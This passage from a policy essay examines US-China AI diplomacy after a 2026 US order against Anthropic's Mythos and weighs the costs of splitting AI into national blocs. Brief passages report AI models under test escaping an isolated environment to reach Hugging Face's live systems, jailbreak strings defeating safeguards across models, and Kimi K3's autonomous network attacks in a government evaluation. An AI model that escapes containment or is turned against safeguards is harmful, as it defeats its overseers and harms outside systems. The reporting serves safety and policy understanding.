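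Past nuclear agreements are somewhat encouraging. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on reporting such accidents. In both cases, governments agreed on what they could check or had an obvious interest in knowing.

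Something similar might work for AI. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for testing models before release, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The United States could then require American companies that host foreign open-weight models to accept only those that pass. Testers would need access to the finished model but not to details of its training. Such testing would not reveal models that a company or an army kept to itself, and those may be the most dangerous.

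The two governments also share an interest in keeping such tools from criminals and terrorists. If the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models and China did not, these groups could use a Chinese one. That would harm both governments, so this is probably the easiest place for them to start.

### What the comparison got right and wrong

Someone who used Libra as a guide at the start of 2026 would have predicted several things correctly. The home government decided the matter without a new law. Like Libra's organisers, Anthropic negotiated with the government, and it did not fight the June order in court. American officials stepped in around the time of release, and the developer had to satisfy them. Lutnick eased the order after Anthropic made commitments about future launches. Other countries announced public alternatives, as the EU had with the digital euro.

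Someone reasoning from Libra would probably have expected foreign governments to help stop a powerful private system, but they asked for Mythos instead. Libra's opponents in Europe had feared that a company might escape all government control, whereas in June 2026 Europeans mostly feared that the company behind Mythos could not escape control by its own government. The comparison also wrongly suggested that a block would last. Officials kept Libra and its successor off the market until its backers abandoned the project, but the June order lasted only 18 days.

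The events of 2026 did not clearly disprove the idea that governments will act together against a dangerous technology. No group of governments tried to stop a frontier model that year, so nobody knows how the others would have responded. The allies objected to losing a service, and many of them might still support limits that applied to everyone. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both powers want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". That obstacle may not be permanent.

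### Events that would settle the disagreement

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before then. If both leaders merely welcome the standards, that will be weak evidence that they mean to act, because praise commits them to nothing. A list of tests that models must pass would be better evidence.

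The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and they have said they will maintain it. If it breaks down and the AI channel survives, fear of accidents is probably stronger than the rivalry. The first serious incident will be a harder test of the channel, since the country where it happens will have to choose between warning its rival quickly and hiding the incident to avoid embarrassment.

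Another American order against foreign users would show whether bargaining had achieved anything since June. If Washington exempted its allies or gave them notice, it would seem much more plausible that governments will bargain for access. If it cut them off again, more allies would probably decide to build their own AI or rely on open-weight models.

The clearest test will come at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. If the United States and China both sign an agreement that lets outsiders test models and delays the release of those that fail, governments will have treated AI roughly as they treated Libra. If they sign only general principles, the Compact will resemble the G7's 2023 voluntary code for AI developers. If one or both stay out, the remaining governments could still agree on rules for their own markets, but the most capable models would mostly come from countries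 the agreement did not bind.

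## What a fragmented AI world would cost

If the United States and China sign no binding agreement, other governments will go on protecting themselves one at a time. Each measure may be sensible for the country that takes it, but together they could split AI into blocs with incompatible systems, suppliers and rules. Economists have started to estimate the economic cost of this fragmentation, mostly by modelling hypothetical scenarios. The harm to safety could be greater, but nobody has measured it.

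### How a cutoff can end in separate blocs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that global networks tend to grow unevenly because newcomers prefer to connect where everyone else already is. Most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, which businesses built to save money. But every hub is in some country, and that country's government can exploit its control of the hub to coerce others, which the paper calls weaponized interdependence.

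To exploit a network, a government needs legal authority over its hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman tested this on the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. The United States had mostly used its position on the internet for surveillance, partly because it lacked similar institutions for cutting others off. It already had such an institution for AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied its export-control powers to Anthropic.

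A cutoff, or even the threat of one, prompts other countries to look for substitutes. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians discussed removing it from SWIFT, and China launched a payment system for its own currency in 2015. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the pattern as "coercion invites exit". During the June cutoff, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires".

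Substitutes usually start out more expensive or less capable than the products they replace, so governments protect them. A government that has paid for a national cloud steers public contracts towards it to keep it in use. Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions* cites South Korea, whose security certification rules effectively kept foreign cloud companies out of public-sector work.

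Protecting domestic firms costs foreign firms sales, and their governments may retaliate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes China's 2025 limits on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals as retaliation for American technology controls, although tariffs also played a part. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it could not get enough rare-earth magnets.

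Each round makes the original fear look justified. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because governments that expect hostility cooperate less and so create the hostility they feared. But the process can stop at any step. INSTEX, a channel European governments set up in 2019 to trade with Iran despite US sanctions, completed only one transaction before its owners closed it. Washington lifted the June order after 18 days, and South Korea has begun to open some public contracts to foreign cloud companies.

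### Paying for the same thing many times

The most direct cost is that many countries pay to build what already exists elsewhere. Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026) compared five policies for Asia-Pacific countries. The most open policy kept access to global cloud companies and added safeguards only for sensitive work, while the strictest required domestic ownership of the entire AI supply chain.

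Mohanty, in *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, estimates the extra direct cost of the strictest policy between 2025 and 2035 at $149.7 billion for Japan, $102.5 billion for India and $29.1 billion for Singapore. Singapore's cost is the smallest in dollars, but at 0.4 per cent of GDP it is twice India's share. Smaller national data centres would also use more energy and water for the same work than those of the largest cloud companies.

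Oxford Economics reached these figures by dividing the world's 2024 AI computing power among countries according to their GDP and how many of their firms used AI, then projecting how much each would need at home. The study's sponsor, the AI Adoption Initiative, promotes the use of AI. Few governments plan anything as strict as the most expensive policy, so the figures are better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

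The study also leaves out the benefit of being able to keep working through a cutoff. Japan's extra cost is about 0.3 per cent of its GDP, which would be a fair insurance premium if there were a one in ten chance each year of a cutoff that cost Japan 3 per cent of its GDP. Losing two models for 18 days cost far less than that, but losing every leading foreign model for a year might cost that much.

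### Smaller markets

A developer pays only once to train a model, however many people use it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and the developer must recover the money within a year, before a better model replaces it. One developer can sell only in a bloc of 450 million people, about the population of the European Union. Another can sell to 4 billion people, about half the world. In both markets, one person in ten becomes a customer, and answering each customer's questions costs $20 a year.

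| | 450 million people | 4 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost per person | $2.22 | $0.25 |
| Development cost per customer | $22.22 | $2.50 |
| Total cost per customer, including $20 for running the model | $42.22 | $22.50 |

Per customer, the developer in the smaller market pays almost nine times as much for development but less than twice as much in total, because the cost of running a model grows with use. The disadvantage is therefore greatest for products that are expensive to develop and cheap to run.

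The developer in the smaller market could also build a cheaper model. If it spent the same 25 cents per person as its rival, its budget would be $112.5 million. At the recent pace of improvement in training methods, that would pay for a model about two years behind its rival's.

The example exaggerates Europe's problem in one respect, because Europeans earn more than most people in the larger market would. European companies can sell abroad today, but fragmentation would take that option away. Nobody has measured how much a smaller market would hold back AI developers, though the choice of countries in the Asia-Pacific study suggests that size matters. According to Computer Weekly, the study's researchers left out China because they thought most of the region could not copy its closed market without its scale.

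### Rules that do not fit together

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that if every country controlled its whole AI supply chain, the world could split into isolated "AI islands". A company that wanted to sell everywhere would have to meet each island's standards separately, and it might skip the smaller ones. Brookings and CEPS, the think tanks that published the study, receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would all lose sales in such a world. The think tanks disclose the donations and say the money does not influence the findings.

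Fragmented regulation already delays some AI releases. Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but people in the European Union had to wait until July because Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. The delay had some benefit, since Google gave users more information and more control over their data before the EU launch.

Rules that differ between countries can also be weaker. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that countries acting alone leave gaps between jurisdictions, through which people usually evade controls. For example, smugglers have allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore to get restricted chips into China.

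### Slower spread to poorer countries

Countries that are behind in AI need foreign chips, money and expertise to catch up, so barriers between blocs hurt them most. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models a world economy in which political distance between countries makes cross-border investment more expensive. In the model, rising tension increases the price of imported AI equipment, so firms invest less in AI and hire fewer people.

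One study measures the cost of fragmentation as the share of their lifetime consumption people would give up to avoid it. At roughly today's level of tension, that share is 0.42 to 1.02 per cent, or $210 to $510 a year for a household that spends $50,000 annually. AI accounts for about 38 per cent of the loss. The loss depends on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, which economists still dispute.

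Countries behind in AI lose between 4 and 8.8 times as much as the leaders. In one scenario, the leading country gains slightly because tension makes investing in AI at home relatively more profitable. Within countries, the poorest fifth of households lose 2.5 times as much as the richest fifth because they depend more on wages.

Some countries could benefit from being on reasonable terms with both blocs. In the model, a country such as Mexico gains 0.35 to 0.72 per cent of lifetime consumption while tension is moderate, because investment passes through it. The gain disappears if the blocs separate almost completely.

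Toledo and Montes-Rojas also find that extreme tension would cost about five times as much as today's tension. This result is less reliable because they assume that the barrier to investment rises linearly with tension, but their figure for the barrier at extreme tension is about two and a half times what that assumption gives.

Asia-Pacific countries could also lose from their own restrictions. Mohanty reports that the strictest sovereignty policies could delay firms' use of AI by three to five years. By 2035 India would lose an estimated $54.7 billion in output and Japan $58.2 billion. India produces much less per person, so a loss of almost the same size would hurt its people more.

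Broader estimates cover trade and finance. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the cost of existing fragmentation at $213 billion to $307 billion a year. NERA, the consultancy that supplied the analysis, modelled tariffs, investment restrictions and exclusion from payment systems. Western countries currently lose the most. If East and West separated completely, world GDP would fall by 6.4 per cent, and countries outside both blocs would lose 10.7 per cent.

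These figures are similar to those in a January 2023 study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, which estimated that severe trade fragmentation could cost almost 7 per cent of world output, and that some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent if technology also fragmented. Neither estimate accounts for access to frontier AI, so a country that lost that access might lose more output.

### Safety findings that stay at home

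When developers in different countries find the same danger, they can learn from each other's mistakes. A government that sees AI as a weapon in a rivalry has a reason to keep such findings secret, because publishing them would reveal what its models can do.

An incident in July 2026 shows how others can gain from openness. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Because OpenAI disclosed this, other companies could check their own test environments. But much of what defenders know about AI-enabled attacks depends on companies choosing to disclose them.

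Some cooperation has continued despite the rivalry. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a month after Washington had refused to exempt Britain from its order against Anthropic. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Other governments therefore had an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities before anyone could download it.

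In the assessment, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into completely. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, typically stopped six steps earlier than Kimi K3. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access. They noted that the test was limited because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

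The assessment was the work of two allies, the United States and Britain, but it also passed safety information between them and China without any agreement with the Chinese government. The evaluators could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released it, and Moonshot could read the results. AISI planned more tests of its own once the weights were out, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released them. If China stopped its companies from publishing models, foreign evaluators would lose much of this access.

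The two governments themselves cooperate much less. In Paris in February 2025, China presented its own network of AI safety organisations, but The Cairo Review argues that American controls on chips have blocked progress towards safety rules that both countries would accept. No one knows how many accidents better sharing would prevent.

### Faster racing

Countries that fear falling behind may take less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of

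c − s

wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose that team A has a skill of 0.6, team B has a skill of 0.5, and both choose a care level of 0.6. A wins with a score of 0 against −0.1, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If B cuts its care to 0.4, its score rises to 0.1. B then wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. A has to cut its care below 0.5 to regain the lead.

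In this model, more teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Fragmentation would increase hostility, though it might not add many serious competitors, since most national AI programmes are far behind the leaders. Surprisingly, though, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, so the secrecy that comes with fragmentation could make the race slightly safer.

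Supporters of chip controls argue that fragmentation can slow the race, because American companies can spend more time on safety if China has too few chips to catch up. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals charged.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that a lead lasts long enough to justify weakening safety rules. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The Cairo Review warns of a worse outcome, in which one government attacks the other's data centres because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Frazier expects military projects to take money and researchers away from uses such as health care and climate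 science. These arguments about incentives may well be right, but no one has shown that fragmentation has made any developer less careful so far.

### The case for several suppliers

People who favour more national AI think the greater danger is everyone depending on a few companies. Chatham House argues that an AI system in which "no single actor controls every layer" is harder to corrupt or collapse. Suppose a ministry uses one foreign supplier and has a 10 per cent chance of losing it in any year. If it adds a second supplier with the same, independent risk, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 per cent. The risks are not always independent, though, since a serious crisis between Washington and Beijing could interrupt American and Chinese services at once.

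Competition also gives customers more bargaining power. Tanner and colleagues accept that dependence on a few firms can lock customers in and leave them with unfair terms. Rival suppliers can change what the leading firms offer. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August, the company released its first open-weight language models in more than five years. Pressure from DeepSeek was probably one of several reasons for the release.

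Varied systems may also fail in different ways. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. AI models can share weaknesses too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that text strings designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on closed ones. Their best method succeeded in about 88 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2 per cent against Anthropic's Claude 2. An organisation that used both would have been safer than one that relied on GPT-3.5 alone.

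Variety also matters for culture. Singapore built its SEA-LION models partly to avoid what its developers saw as a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan built TAIDE partly as an alternative to Chinese models that follow the Communist Party's values. Tanner and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, an "AI monoculture", but also warn that governments can use the language of sovereignty to justify surveillance and censorship. Citizens who once depended on a foreign company would then depend on the state, and might have no other supplier.

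Most of these benefits come from having a choice of suppliers, which fragmentation can reduce. A country that bans foreign AI to protect a single national company still has only one supplier. Supporters of protection reply that open markets have not produced much choice either, since European cloud companies lost about half their share of the European market while it was open. They think a new supplier needs some protected customers before it can compete.

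Satellite navigation suggests that countries can build their own systems without splitting the world into blocs. The United States and the European Union argued for years over Galileo, the European system, but in 2004 they agreed to make its signals compatible with those of GPS. Ordinary phones now use both.
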